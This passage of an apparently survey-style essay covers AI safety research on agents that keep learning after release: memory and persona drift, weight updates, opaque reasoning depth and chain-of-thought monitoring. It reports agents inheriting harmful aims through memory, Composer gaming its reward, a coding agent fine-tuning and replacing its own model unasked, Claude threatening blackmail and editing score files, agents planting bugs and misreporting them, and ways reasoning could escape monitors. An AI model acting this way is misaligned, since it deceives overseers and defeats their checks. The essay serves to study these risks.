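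An agent's own history can have the same effect. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. In a simulated emergency room, by contrast, most models recovered well from a weaker model's mistakes. The researchers suspect this was because the task was simpler.

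Some of this drift is probably not a change of goal. Several models named the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but never sold the old stocks. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of drift. The goal may be missing from the later context, or it may still be there while the model loses track of what it refers to. For example, if a summary of the coding agent's session omits its instructions, the agent may neglect them without preferring anything else.

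Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of Mallen's idea in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*. They prompted one agent to have a harmful or unwanted aim that it could not yet carry out, then gave its memory to a second agent with ordinary instructions and an unrelated task. Across ten models, the second agent acted on the inherited aim in 58% of runs when the first agent's prompt stated the aim, and in 18% when the prompt described only that agent's values. This never happened without the misaligned prompt. In five of eight cases where the memory kept growing, the first agent's note in it was still about as effective after 100 unrelated sessions.

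This is direct evidence that a memory can carry an aim from one session to another while the weights stay the same. The researchers had to supply the aims, so it does not show how often agents would form such aims on their own. Das and colleagues do cite a UK AI Security Institute incident report in which misaligned goals survived repeated summaries of an agent's context during a security test.

### Agents that edit their own values

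There is less evidence for value systematisation. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts, starting from an empty one. Each model could draft a new version, test it in conversations, adopt it, and continue or stop. In some of the 54 runs the goal was a better version of the model, in some it was a happier one, and in others there was no set goal.

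The two Claude models always eventually decided that no further change was needed, whereas GPT-4o did so in only 11% of runs. Honesty, clarity and curiosity kept appearing in the prompts of all six models, even in a run of more than 100 versions. This counts against the idea that reflection quickly leads to strange values. But Stroganov measured the content of the prompts rather than the models' behavior, and the models had no task that might have brought their values into conflict.

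*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) tested agents that worked on programming problems and could revise a written statement of their values after each round. According to a preliminary reading, the statements became longer and more specific to the task. The gap between the best and worst average scores was three times as large when the values were fixed as when the agents could revise them. The work seems to have shaped the stated values more than abstract reflection did, which again resembles the first route.

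### Whether trained character resists

One reply to Herd and Mallen is that developers can train an agent's character firmly enough that nothing it reads will change it. The newer models' steadiness in the investment fund and GPT-4.1's smaller loss of alignment in the Hitler experiment support this. In one of Das and colleagues' runs, the agent in a later session identified the inherited aim as malicious and wrote a warning into the memory, after which the aim had no further effect.

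Berczi and colleagues also tested whether context could undo fine-tuning. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the biographical facts, then tried to restore the usual assistant persona by putting ordinary answers in the context. This recovered 68% of the lost alignment in a model trained for two rounds, but only 14% in one trained for five. More training can therefore make a persona much harder to dislodge, and this may also be true of a good persona.

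In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, such training makes b more negative. With the invented numbers used earlier, changing b from −4 to −8 raises the crossover point from 16 examples to 64. The crossover point is still finite, so an agent that runs for months could reach it if enough of what it reads counts as evidence for a different character. But ordinary coding sessions kept Lu and colleagues' models close to the assistant persona, so most of an agent's work may count as evidence for its default character.

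Resistance can also be built in from outside. Lu and colleagues adjusted the activations whenever they fell below a normal level τ on the assistant axis:

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0).

If v has length 1, τ = 2 and h · v = −1, the formula adds 3v, which raises h · v to 2. If h · v is already above 2, nothing changes. In Qwen and Llama, this method reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a bad persona, without lowering scores on four ability tests. The evidence suggests that resistance is a matter of degree. Models that resisted direct pressure were still influenced by a misleading history, and opinions changed easily even in models whose character seemed stable.

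### A repertoire that researchers could map

Another reply is that personas change but nothing new has appeared. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) summarises a view that early training on text teaches a model to simulate many characters, and alignment training selects one as the default. If context merely selects another of these characters, researchers could look for the dangerous ones in the frozen model before release.

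The failure of the bird names and Israeli dishes fits this view, since neither points to a familiar character. Lu and colleagues provide stronger support from versions of Gemma and Llama that had not yet been trained as assistants. When steered along the assistant axis, these models described themselves more often in terms of helpful human roles, such as therapist or consultant. In Gemma, the main dimensions along which characters differ were also nearly identical before and after assistant training. Most of this map of characters therefore seems to exist in the weights before that training.

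Findings about personas made before release should therefore remain useful, although someone would still have to monitor which persona is active and check that directions found with short prompts keep their meaning in long sessions. These findings help much less with Herd's kind of change. An agent that believes its users only care whether the tests pass can do the wrong thing while remaining the same helpful assistant, at the same point on the axis. The belief is in the note, and nobody could have listed every such note in advance.

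### Reading and deleting the memory

People can read and delete text memories, and if the weights are frozen, deleting all of them restores the agent's original behaviour. Partial removal may leave the behaviour changed. In one run in *Layered Mutability* (2026), the researchers edited an agent's description of itself, let it build up 50 memories, and then restored the old description but kept the memories. The agent's answers remained nearly as far from the original ones as before the restoration. The memories may have preserved the change, though the run doesn't prove it. If the researchers had also cleared the memories, the model would have received exactly the same input as at the start.

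Mallen likewise points out that developers can nearly always reset such an agent, and suggests having a copy without the memory monitor its actions. But a full reset also erases the useful skills stored in memory, so a developer would want to remove only the harmful notes, and would first have to recognise them. Das and colleagues found that having a model screen each note before storage roughly halved the spread of misaligned aims. If a note reads like ordinary workplace advice, its effect may become clear only when an agent acts on it. Agents also leave traces outside their official memory store, such as in the shared codebases and chat workspaces that Mallen mentions. Later instances will read these as part of their work even if someone has emptied the store.

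## Learning after release that is stored as vectors or weights

Deleting an agent's notes resets it only if the notes hold everything it has learned since release. An agent might instead store what it learns as vectors or in weights, which people can't read the way they read notes. If the main weights change, even earlier findings about those weights may no longer be true.

*Angles of attack for continual learning safety* (2026), an essay from the research group Aether, suggests judging a memory by four things: whether it consists of text or vectors, whether people can see how the agent retrieves it, whether they can detach it from the model, and whether the agent has to reason about it in writing before using it. Text notes do well on all four, and the other forms get harder to inspect from row to row:

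| Where the lesson is | What an inspector can read | How to remove it | Earlier findings about θ₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text notes | The lesson itself | Delete the note | Stay true |
| Stored vectors | The source documents, if someone kept them | Unload the vectors | Stay true |
| Add-on weight modules | The training data, if someone kept it | Detach the module | Stay true of the original weights, which now run alongside new ones |
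| Main weights | The difference from an earlier copy | Restore the earlier copy | May become false |

### Vectors in place of documents

A key-value cache normally grows with the context, which makes long documents expensive to use. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, train a much smaller cache for a set of documents in advance. A model first writes practice conversations about the documents D. Gradient descent then adjusts the numbers in a small cache Z, while the model's weights stay frozen, until

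P(X | θ₀, Z, q) ≈ P(X | θ₀, D, q)

for the questions q in those conversations. From then on, the software loads Z instead of D. Eyuboglu and colleagues report that this raised throughput, the amount of work a server gets through in a given time, by a factor of 26 while maintaining quality. A cartridge can take up to 40 times less memory than the full cache, so a codebase of 100,000 tokens might fit in the space of 2,500. An agent could store its own past sessions in the same way.

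Unlike an ordinary cache, a cartridge gets its numbers from training, so they need not match what the model would compute from any text. An inspector can read the documents the cartridge was made from, but can't easily confirm that its vectors contain the same information and nothing else. *Learned Structure in Cartridges*, a first attempt to study these vectors, suggests that the keys direct the model to the right part of the compressed material, while most of the compression happens in the values. This roughly explains how a cartridge works, but doesn't show what a particular one contains.

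### Small modules of extra weights

The most common add-on module is a LoRA adapter, which leaves a weight matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

W′ = W + BA.

If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 16 needs only 128,000 (2 × 16 × 4,000).

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) used such adapters to teach Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts, one after another, such as that the metal Zorvathine melts when it gets colder than −10 °C. After each fact, they merged the adapter into W and trained a new one for the next. The final model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts when they had taught each fact by repeating one statement in two formats, and 46% when they had used 24 varied examples per fact.

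They then taught one fact, followed by ten others, and varied the method for the first fact and for the later ten separately. The table gives the accuracy on the first fact after all eleven had been taught.

| Original fact taught by | Ten later facts taught by repetition | Ten later facts taught by varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Whether the model could still use an earlier fact depended almost entirely on how the researchers taught it later ones. An inspector who tests the model on a fact right after an update therefore can't tell how long the result will hold.

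Forgotten facts also left traces in the weights. In 54 cases from the repetition runs, the model failed every question about a fact, yet a median of 69% of the original rise in the statement's log-probability remained. Someone relying on a behavioural test could conclude that an unwanted lesson was gone when part of it remained.

O'Neill and colleagues also tested a version that left all the adapters separate. Its accuracy on questions that required applying or combining facts was 44.4%, compared with 45.6% for merged adapters. The comparison isn't exact, because the separate adapters modified fewer matrices, but it suggests that modules can stay detachable with little loss of accuracy. Removing a single adapter from the middle of the series could still cause problems, because the later ones were trained with it in place.

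### Changes to the main weights

Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, updates all the weights of its model Composer using feedback from its users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026), describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. The company collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version.
2. It turns the users' responses into rewards.
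3. It adjusts the weights so that the model earns higher rewards.
4. It runs automated evaluations, and releases the new version if they show no significant decline.

In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits survived in the codebase 2.28% more often after such training, and dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.13%. The model also learned two ways to avoid penalties. The training at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer made invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

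A model can also edit its weights without any training. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B its graded answers to practice problems, a Python session in which it could change its own weights, and 20 opportunities to run itself or read its activations. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The original model often repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. The edited model did this less, so much of the gain may come from finishing answers rather than from better mathematics. A model from the same family with 9 billion weights reduced its own accuracy to zero.

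One of the tools in that experiment replaces a matrix W with

W − α u uᵀ W,

which weakens whatever W writes in the direction u by the fraction α. It is a convenient way to see how an update can falsify a finding. In the earlier worked example, W = [[2, 0], [0, 3]] doubled the first number and tripled the second. Now let u = (0, 1) and α = 0.5. Then u uᵀ W = [[0, 0], [0, 3]], and the edited matrix is [[2, 0], [0, 1.5]]. It still doubles the first number, but it no longer triples the second.

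A weight update can make a finding about the weights false, so the finding has to be checked again, whereas a text note can only stop it from explaining the behaviour. Real updates are rarely as tidy as this one. *Non-Interfering Weight Fields* (2026) points out that training for a new ability changes the same weights that hold the existing ones. In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026) distinguish concentrated collisions between new learning and existing knowledge from erosion that builds up over many updates. Over longer periods, updates also reshape the internal geometry that later learning depends on. The effect of a single update may therefore be a poor guide to the combined effect of many.

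### Bounded and unbounded updates

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls updates unbounded if they can take an agent arbitrarily far from the version that its developers tested. Updates are bounded if something keeps the agent near that version:

distance(θ_t, θ₀) ≤ B for every t.

Many small updates can add up to a large change in the weights unless something limits the total. If each update moves the weights by at most 0.01 units, a hundred updates could move them by as much as 1 unit, and ten thousand by as much as 100.

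How one measures the distance also matters. Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one matrix with large random numbers, and the damaged model solved almost nothing, although nearly all its weights were unchanged. A limit on behaviour may be more useful than a count of changed weights. *Angles of attack* suggests letting the updated model write while software adds up how far its token probabilities diverge from those of the tested model. Once the total passes a threshold, the tested model takes over. This limits how much of any one answer can depend on later learning.

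*In-Cell Learning* (2026) keeps its updates provably within a set of weights that corresponds to the same 4-bit file a company released. Benchmark reports, safety reviews and official approvals all refer to the exact numbers in that file, and the paper argues that losing this certification is a bigger drawback of further learning than the computing time. The bound makes it easy to return to the certified version. But the running model must differ from that version if it has learned anything, so an unchanged file doesn't prove that the old tests still describe the model's behaviour.

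Drift may also level off without a formal limit. *PRISM: Demystifying Retention and Interaction in Mid-Training* (2026; unrelated to the PRISM method for listing a model's instructions) found that, in two model families, most of the weight change during reinforcement learning came in the first 200 to 400 of 960 steps. However, those models followed one training programme, while a deployed agent keeps meeting new tasks.

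The continual-learning essay predicts that companies will mostly keep agents with unbounded updates in-house. Competition could change that, especially if developers of open models release such agents and they turn out to be much more capable. The essay quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who doubts that language models can ever invent one new field after another, as humans have, and thinks they would certainly need weight updates to do it.

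### When safety checks no longer come last

Developers now finish changing a model before they run the final safety tests. The essay calls this the last-mover advantage of safety measures, and argues that continual learning removes it. Tests before release become less informative, because it is hard to simulate months of experiences that build on one another. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data helps less, because the agent can learn it later, and a malicious user could supply it in harmless-looking pieces. Monitoring also gets harder if the agent learns from a monitor's scores, because it is then in effect training to get past the monitor.

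All this applies to text memory to some extent, but a filter can at least read what the agent has saved. Weight updates can also keep part of this advantage. Cursor, for example, tests every version of Composer before release. At its fastest pace it releases an update every five hours, which is enough time for automated tests but hardly for a new study of the model's circuits. If each update had an independent 1% chance of making a particular finding false, the finding would be about as likely to be false as true after 69 updates, or about two weeks at that pace.

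Developers may not know that a model has changed. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026) describes controlled experiments by the security company Irregular in which a coding agent with a routine maintenance task fine-tuned and replaced the model it ran on, though nobody had told it to.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative makes the same point about official testing in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). A government institute tests and reports on a model M, but if the model keeps learning, users interact with changed versions, M′, M″ and so on. In the article's hypothetical example, a coding assistant refuses to write malware, but users who object often turn out to be security professionals with a good reason for asking. An assistant that learns to satisfy them could gradually refuse less, without anyone attacking it,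 because the weights that produce refusals overlap with the weights that change. The article's proposed remedies include limits on drift that trigger a new evaluation when exceeded, and detailed logs of what the model has learned.

Samuel Knoche, in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026), argues that language models might quickly gain a great deal of ability if someone found a good way to carry what they learn from context into their weights. He calls this potential gain an overhang because models already have vast knowledge in their weights and can take in hundreds of pages of context, but lack a way to transfer what they learn from one to the other. His evidence includes Titans, a Google design with a separate memory network that adjusts its own weights as the model reads. Surprising input causes a larger adjustment, and older associations gradually fade. After fine-tuning, Titans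 answered over 90% of questions correctly on a test with contexts of a million tokens.

But the largest Titans model had only 760 million weights, so this is weak evidence about leading models. Knoche also acknowledges that giving each user different weights would make models much more expensive to run, because servers save money by processing many users' requests together. Composer avoids this cost by giving all its users the same update.

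### Testing a trajectory instead of a snapshot

If the system keeps changing, evaluators could test how it changes. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), describe the output as a draw from

p(· | z_s,t, x),

where x is the input and z_s,t is the system's whole state after turn t of session s, including its context, its memories and its weights. A frozen system without memory has the same z throughout. For any other system, a test at release measures only the starting point.

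Pacchiardi and colleagues propose sandboxes in which a system works through many simulated sessions with ordinary users, hostile users and tasks of its own choosing. At intervals, evaluators pause the system's learning and measure its abilities and tendencies. They then use the records to train a monitor that predicts a system's later behavior from its current state and upcoming inputs. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite Bigelow and colleagues' formula for persona shifts as an early example, although it covers only learning within a context.

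Two properties of the system could make this plan fail. The system might be chaotic, so that tiny differences grow until prediction fails. If a difference doubled with every session, one of 0.001 would exceed 1 after ten sessions. The system might also have several attractors, which are states that it tends to settle into and stay in. Every run in the sandbox could end in a harmless attractor while a rare series of inputs leads to a harmful one. Even many good runs cannot rule out either problem, though a single run can reveal one. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that nobody knows how common these problems are, and that developers can design learning rules that damp small differences or stop when predictions become unreliable. Their proposal is a research programme with no results yet for agents whose weights change.

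### Comparing the model before and after

When a model's weights change, researchers can study the change itself, which is the best reply to the worry that earlier findings no longer apply. They often have copies of the model from before and after an update, and the difference may be easier to understand than either copy. Some earlier findings may also still hold, because fine-tuning seems mostly to adjust abilities that a model already has, and some directions in the activations keep their role when developers turn a base model into an assistant.

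Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduce a method called the Activation Difference Lens. It works as follows:

1. Both copies read the first five tokens of 10,000 random texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. For each token position j, the researchers take the average difference between the two copies' activations at a middle layer, δ_j = average of (h_after − h_before).
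3. They translate δ_j into words by inserting it into a simple prompt and recording which tokens the model predicts next.
4. They also add a multiple of δ_j to the activations of the fine-tuned model while it answers ordinary questions.

One of the researchers' models had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. The difference translated into words such as "cat" and "kitty". When the researchers amplified it, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about cat coffee.

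They tested the method on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Some had learned false facts, some gave bad advice, and some were hiding a secret word. An auditing agent based on GPT-5 had to work out what each model had been trained for. The agent either received the lens's results or could only chat with the two copies.

| What the agent had | Questions it could ask | Found the broad goal | Found most of the details |
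|---|---|---|---|
| Lens results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Lens results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

With the lens, the agent identified the broad goal more than twice as often as the best agent without it, and asked a tenth as many questions. The method also worked when the "before" copy was the base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, so a large amount of other training in between did not hide the trace.

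### Why long and varied learning may leave fewer traces

The traces were so clear because every training example had the same theme. Minder and colleagues think the models overfitted, learning to represent cake baking, for example, whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations along δ_j with the original model's values. All three models they tried then predicted the fine-tuning data less well, and two of them predicted random text better.

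When the researchers added a tenth as much text on unrelated subjects to the training data, the trace became much weaker. With equal amounts, the auditing agent could no longer reliably find the broad goal. The models still learned the false facts, though one learned them noticeably less strongly. Ordinary training as a chat assistant, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace.

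What an agent learns at work will often resemble the diluted data. One Composer update draws on billions of tokens from all kinds of programming, so there may be no common theme for the lens to detect. An adapter trained on one company's code is narrower and would probably leave a trace, but an inspector might learn from it only that the agent works on banking software. If the agent had learned to tamper with its tests from a few sessions out of thousands, that change could be too small a part of the difference to notice.

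Researchers could instead recheck mechanisms they already know. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative calls this differential interpretability. If fifty features produce a model's refusals, researchers could test after every batch of updates whether those fifty still work. This would take much less effort than searching the whole model again, and it might reveal damage before the behaviour changes. Mature tools for this do not exist yet, according to the Initiative's article. The check would also miss new mechanisms. For example, updates could leave all fifty features intact but create another route to the output that bypasses them.

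## Whether reasoning that moves into text is easier to inspect

The worry's fifth premise is that no other form of inspection covers what has moved out of the weights. The obvious reply is that most of it has moved into text. The coding agent's note about the ends of loops is an English sentence, and the agent writes out much of its reasoning before it edits a file. A developer who wants to know what the agent had learned by Thursday can read its notes.

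An optimist can go further and argue that gains without retraining make a system easier to inspect. Suppose one company fine-tunes its agent on a month of repairs, another lets its agent keep notes on the same repairs, and the two agents end up equally good. The first agent stores what it learned in weights, which nobody can yet read completely, while the second stores it in a document that any programmer at the company can read, correct or delete. The agent's tool calls and the messages it exchanges with other agents are also text.

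There is evidence that reading such text helps. Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, think that reading chains of thought could catch an intention to misbehave before the model acts on it, although they expect it to miss some cases. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors do better when they read the chain of thought than when they see only the model's actions. Longer chains were typically easier to monitor, so extra reasoning at the time of use can help an inspector.

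One of the tests in that study would suit an agent with a memory. The experimenters change something in the prompt in some runs, and a monitor tries to identify those runs from the chain of thought. With the coding agent, the change could be a single note. If the agent behaves differently with the note but the monitor can't tell whether it was there, the note is affecting the agent in a way that its written reasoning doesn't show.

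A model might write out its reasoning from habit, or because it can't do the task otherwise. Further training can change a habit, so the case that written reasoning is easier to inspect is stronger if the model has to write it out.

### How much a model can compute between readable words

In a transformer, a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the text. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, quantify this limit as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of dependent steps that a system can carry out without passing through anything readable.

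The measure counts the steps that must happen one after another, not the total amount of work. For example, adding eight numbers takes seven additions but only three sequential steps, because four pairs can be added at once, then two pairs, then one.

To make this exact, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a network as a circuit of simple gates. A gate either combines two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number. The depth of a function f is then

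Depth(f) = min over circuits C that compute f of (the length of the longest path through C).

The minimum covers only circuits of reasonable size, since otherwise a giant table of answers would count as a shallow circuit. The opaque serial depth of a whole system is the largest depth of any computation leading from earlier readable points to the next one. Readable points include the prompt and every written token.

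Take a tiny network with one input, two layers of four neurons, and one output:

1. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies its activation function. This takes 2 steps.
2. Each neuron in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step), adds them up (2 steps), and applies its function (1 step), which makes 4.
3. The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step) and adds them up (2 steps), which makes 3.

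The depth is at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. It is usually infeasible to find the shallowest possible circuit, so published values are upper bounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated them by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, where T is the number of tokens in the context:

| Model | Depth with T tokens | Depth at the longest context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
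| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

Depth grows only logarithmically with context length, so a long context adds very little. For the largest model, going from 1,024 tokens to 131,072 raises the depth by 140 steps, or about 1%. The model has 128 times as much material to work with, but it can't do much more step-by-step reasoning without writing it out.

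Other designs behave very differently. In the next table, L is the number of layers, D the number of activations per token, and K the number of reasoning steps.

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Transformer with readable written reasoning | L (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D |
| Transformer that reasons in vectors instead of words | K L (log T + log D) |
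| Transformer with a lasting memory of unreadable vectors | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

The last row matters most for agents that learn after release. A text memory leaves the depth unchanged, because everything carried between sessions passes through readable notes. With a vector memory, each session can continue a computation that the previous one left unfinished. If 1,000 sessions in turn each read a vector, ran Gemma 3 27B once and wrote a new vector, the chain could be more than 11 million steps long, and nobody could read any of the intermediate steps.

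Theory also supports the idea that hard tasks need many serial steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning in a standard model of decisions under uncertainty. If widely believed conjectures hold, shallow circuits can't solve this problem in general, however many steps they run in parallel. A model with limited depth should therefore struggle to do much planning in a single forward pass.

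### What counts as readable

Depth depends heavily on which points count as readable. DiffusionGemma, for example, drafts a block of tokens at once and revises it in up to 48 steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives the model's depth as 23,571 if people can read the intermediate drafts, only 1.1 times the 21,235 of Gemma 4 26B A4B, a conventional model. If they can't, the depth is roughly 48 times as large in the worst case, though the model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps.

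Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a stricter rule that developers could apply before they train a model. Under this rule, an output counts as readable only if it meets three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce it by imitating material that humans understand, such as text or code.
- Nobody has added new kinds of output, such as vectors or invented tokens, to what the model learned to produce.
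- Nobody has altered the model so that it treats the tokens as some other kind of data.

Sheffield and colleagues find that depth by this measure has grown slowly in open-weight models and mostly follows the number of layers. OpenAI's chief scientist, responding to concerns about the design of GPT-6 Astra, likewise said that the depth of the company's current leading models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

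The rule allows ordinary reinforcement learning, even if that training makes the chain of thought illegible in practice. A low depth therefore guarantees that the reasoning passes through tokens, but not that a person can understand those tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that a readable token captures only part of a computation at one moment. The tape-machine programs for Γ had the same problem.

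### Text memory as a convenience that may not last

An agent's memory does not have to be text. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) examines what current oversight relies on. It draws on a literature review and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profit organisations and universities. It treats memory as one of five sources of evidence about a system, along with its behaviour, its chain of thought, its internals, and training that makes models more honest.

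The report's main conclusion is that oversight depends on properties that today's systems happen to have, many of which are likely to erode unless someone preserves them. One of these is readable memory. In Taylor's (2026) summary of the report, current systems store memories and communicate with each other in text, but future ones might use vectors or keep updating their weights. The report identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse, and treats each as uncertain but the overall decline as likely.

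There are commercial reasons to expect some erosion. For instance, a server can handle far more work with the trained caches of Eyuboglu and colleagues than with the original documents. But the experts interviewed for the report disagreed about whether designs that reason in vectors will take over, and interviews can't settle that. The report gives stronger evidence that developers have a choice than that they will choose badly. It recommends that they track and report changes in these properties.

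This limits the optimistic case but doesn't refute it. The fifth premise is false for an agent that keeps its notes in English, because people can inspect what it has learned. The premise comes closer to true if the developer replaces the notes with vectors, even if the agent's abilities and the model's original weights stay the same.

### Harder problems with no written working

A system can keep its memory in text and still do more of its reasoning where nobody can read it. AISI tests for this by asking models to solve mathematics problems without writing any steps. Its own summaries, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and the abstract of *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), report that many of the properties that make systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

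According to a press account, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, with no written working, while the limit for the models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. These times estimate how hard the problems are for a person, not how long the model took.

An increase from 6 to 40 minutes is about 2.7 doublings. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) found that the length of task models can complete without a chain of thought has doubled roughly every year. At that rate, the increase would take almost three years. The two studies may not have measured the same thing, so the comparison is only a rough indication that Astra was a large jump.

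If Astra's opaque serial depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, most of the jump probably came from making better use of the available steps, not from having many more of them. A limit on depth is therefore a poor guide to how hard a problem a future model of the same depth could solve without writing out its reasoning.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) offers part of an explanation. Models that predict text better are also better at reasoning without written steps, and some design changes also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what appears in its chain of thought. OpenAI expects the two trends together to make more intelligent models harder to monitor through their chain of thought.

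In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated the models' lack of control as reassuring. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI's tests in December found that recent models had more control but still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. Those models were following explicit instructions, so the tests don't show how often models control their chains of thought in ordinary use.

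The argument from necessity applies much better to long plans than to short decisions. The project that checked Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days, and an agent could not do that much work without writing some of its reasoning down. But a decision to tamper with a failing test needs only a few seconds of thought, so an agent might make it without writing out its reasoning, and that decision can do a lot of harm.

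### Reading unspoken words from activations

If a model doesn't write out some of its reasoning, an inspector has to look for it in the activations. A probe can detect only a property that someone has chosen in advance. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) introduced a more open-ended tool, the Jacobian lens, which turns an activation into a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later.

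To build the lens for layer ℓ, the researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They considered a small change to the activations h at token t and calculated its effect on the last layer, at that token and at every later one. For very small changes, a matrix known as the Jacobian gives the effect.
2. They averaged these matrices over many tokens in a thousand ordinary texts, which gave a single matrix J_ℓ for the layer:

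   J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t.

3. To read a new activation, they multiplied it by J_ℓ and applied the model's usual last step, which turns activations into token probabilities:

   lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)).

Here "norm" rescales the numbers, W_U gives every token a score, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The second step averages over prompts because a single prompt would mix up words the model is generally ready to output with words that happen to come up in that prompt.

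Each word in the vocabulary corresponds to a direction in the activations. The researchers use "J-space" for what a small number of these directions can express together. In the middle layers, about 25 of these directions were typically active at once, and they accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

That small part has a large effect on the model's answers. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the research, describes a prompt that asks how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in the lens although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. Replacing "France" with "China" in the same way changed Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency.

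### Removing the J-space

The researchers also tested what Claude Sonnet 4.5 can do without its J-space. They gave it fourteen tasks and removed the ten strongest word directions at each token, over a narrower or wider range of layers.

| Tasks | Effect of the removal |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions, sentiment, judging grammar, finding an answer in a passage | Almost none, even over the widest range of layers |
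| Translation, summaries, analogies, trivia, writing sonnets, decoding a simple cipher | Scores fell well below those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model |
| Questions that need two steps of silent reasoning | Accuracy fell to near zero over the widest range |
| School mathematics | Much less harm with written steps than without |

The mathematics result directly supports the optimistic case. The model depended less on the J-space when it wrote out its steps, and the researchers think this is because the text held information that the activations would otherwise have had to hold. At least for this kind of problem, some of the reasoning moves from the activations into the text.

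The lens has also revealed things that the text did not contain. In a test that tempts Claude to blackmail an executive, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens before Claude had written anything. When the researchers suppressed the directions connected with being tested, Claude sometimes threatened blackmail, which it never did without the suppression. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the file of scores instead. "Manipulation" appeared in the lens as the model wrote the false numbers.

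### Long sessions and stored notes

One experiment applied the lens to long agent sessions, using 27 transcripts in which an agent had searched for software bugs, found none, and planted one in the code. The researchers put Claude Haiku 4.5 in the agent's place and asked it for a short progress report. They scored each report from 0, for an open admission, to 1, for presenting the planted bug as real.

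The researchers also trained a second version of Haiku to give honest reflections when interrupted and asked for them. The training lowered the average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, although nobody asked for reflections during the test. Words such as "honestly" and "truth" became more prominent in the lens at the end of the transcripts. When the researchers removed 176 directions for such words, the score rose to 0.22, while the untrained version stayed at 0.25. The directions found with the lens therefore affected behaviour at the end of a long session.

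But each transcript was a single session that the researchers loaded into the context. They did not test a memory that an agent builds up and consults over many sessions, so the results don't show whether the lens would reveal the influence of one retrieved note. They also measured a general inclination towards honesty, which is easier to recognise than a specific false belief.

The researchers point out several limits of the lens:

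- It can name only concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection", a kind of attack hidden in text, shows up as two separate words.
- It gives a list of concepts without the relations between them.
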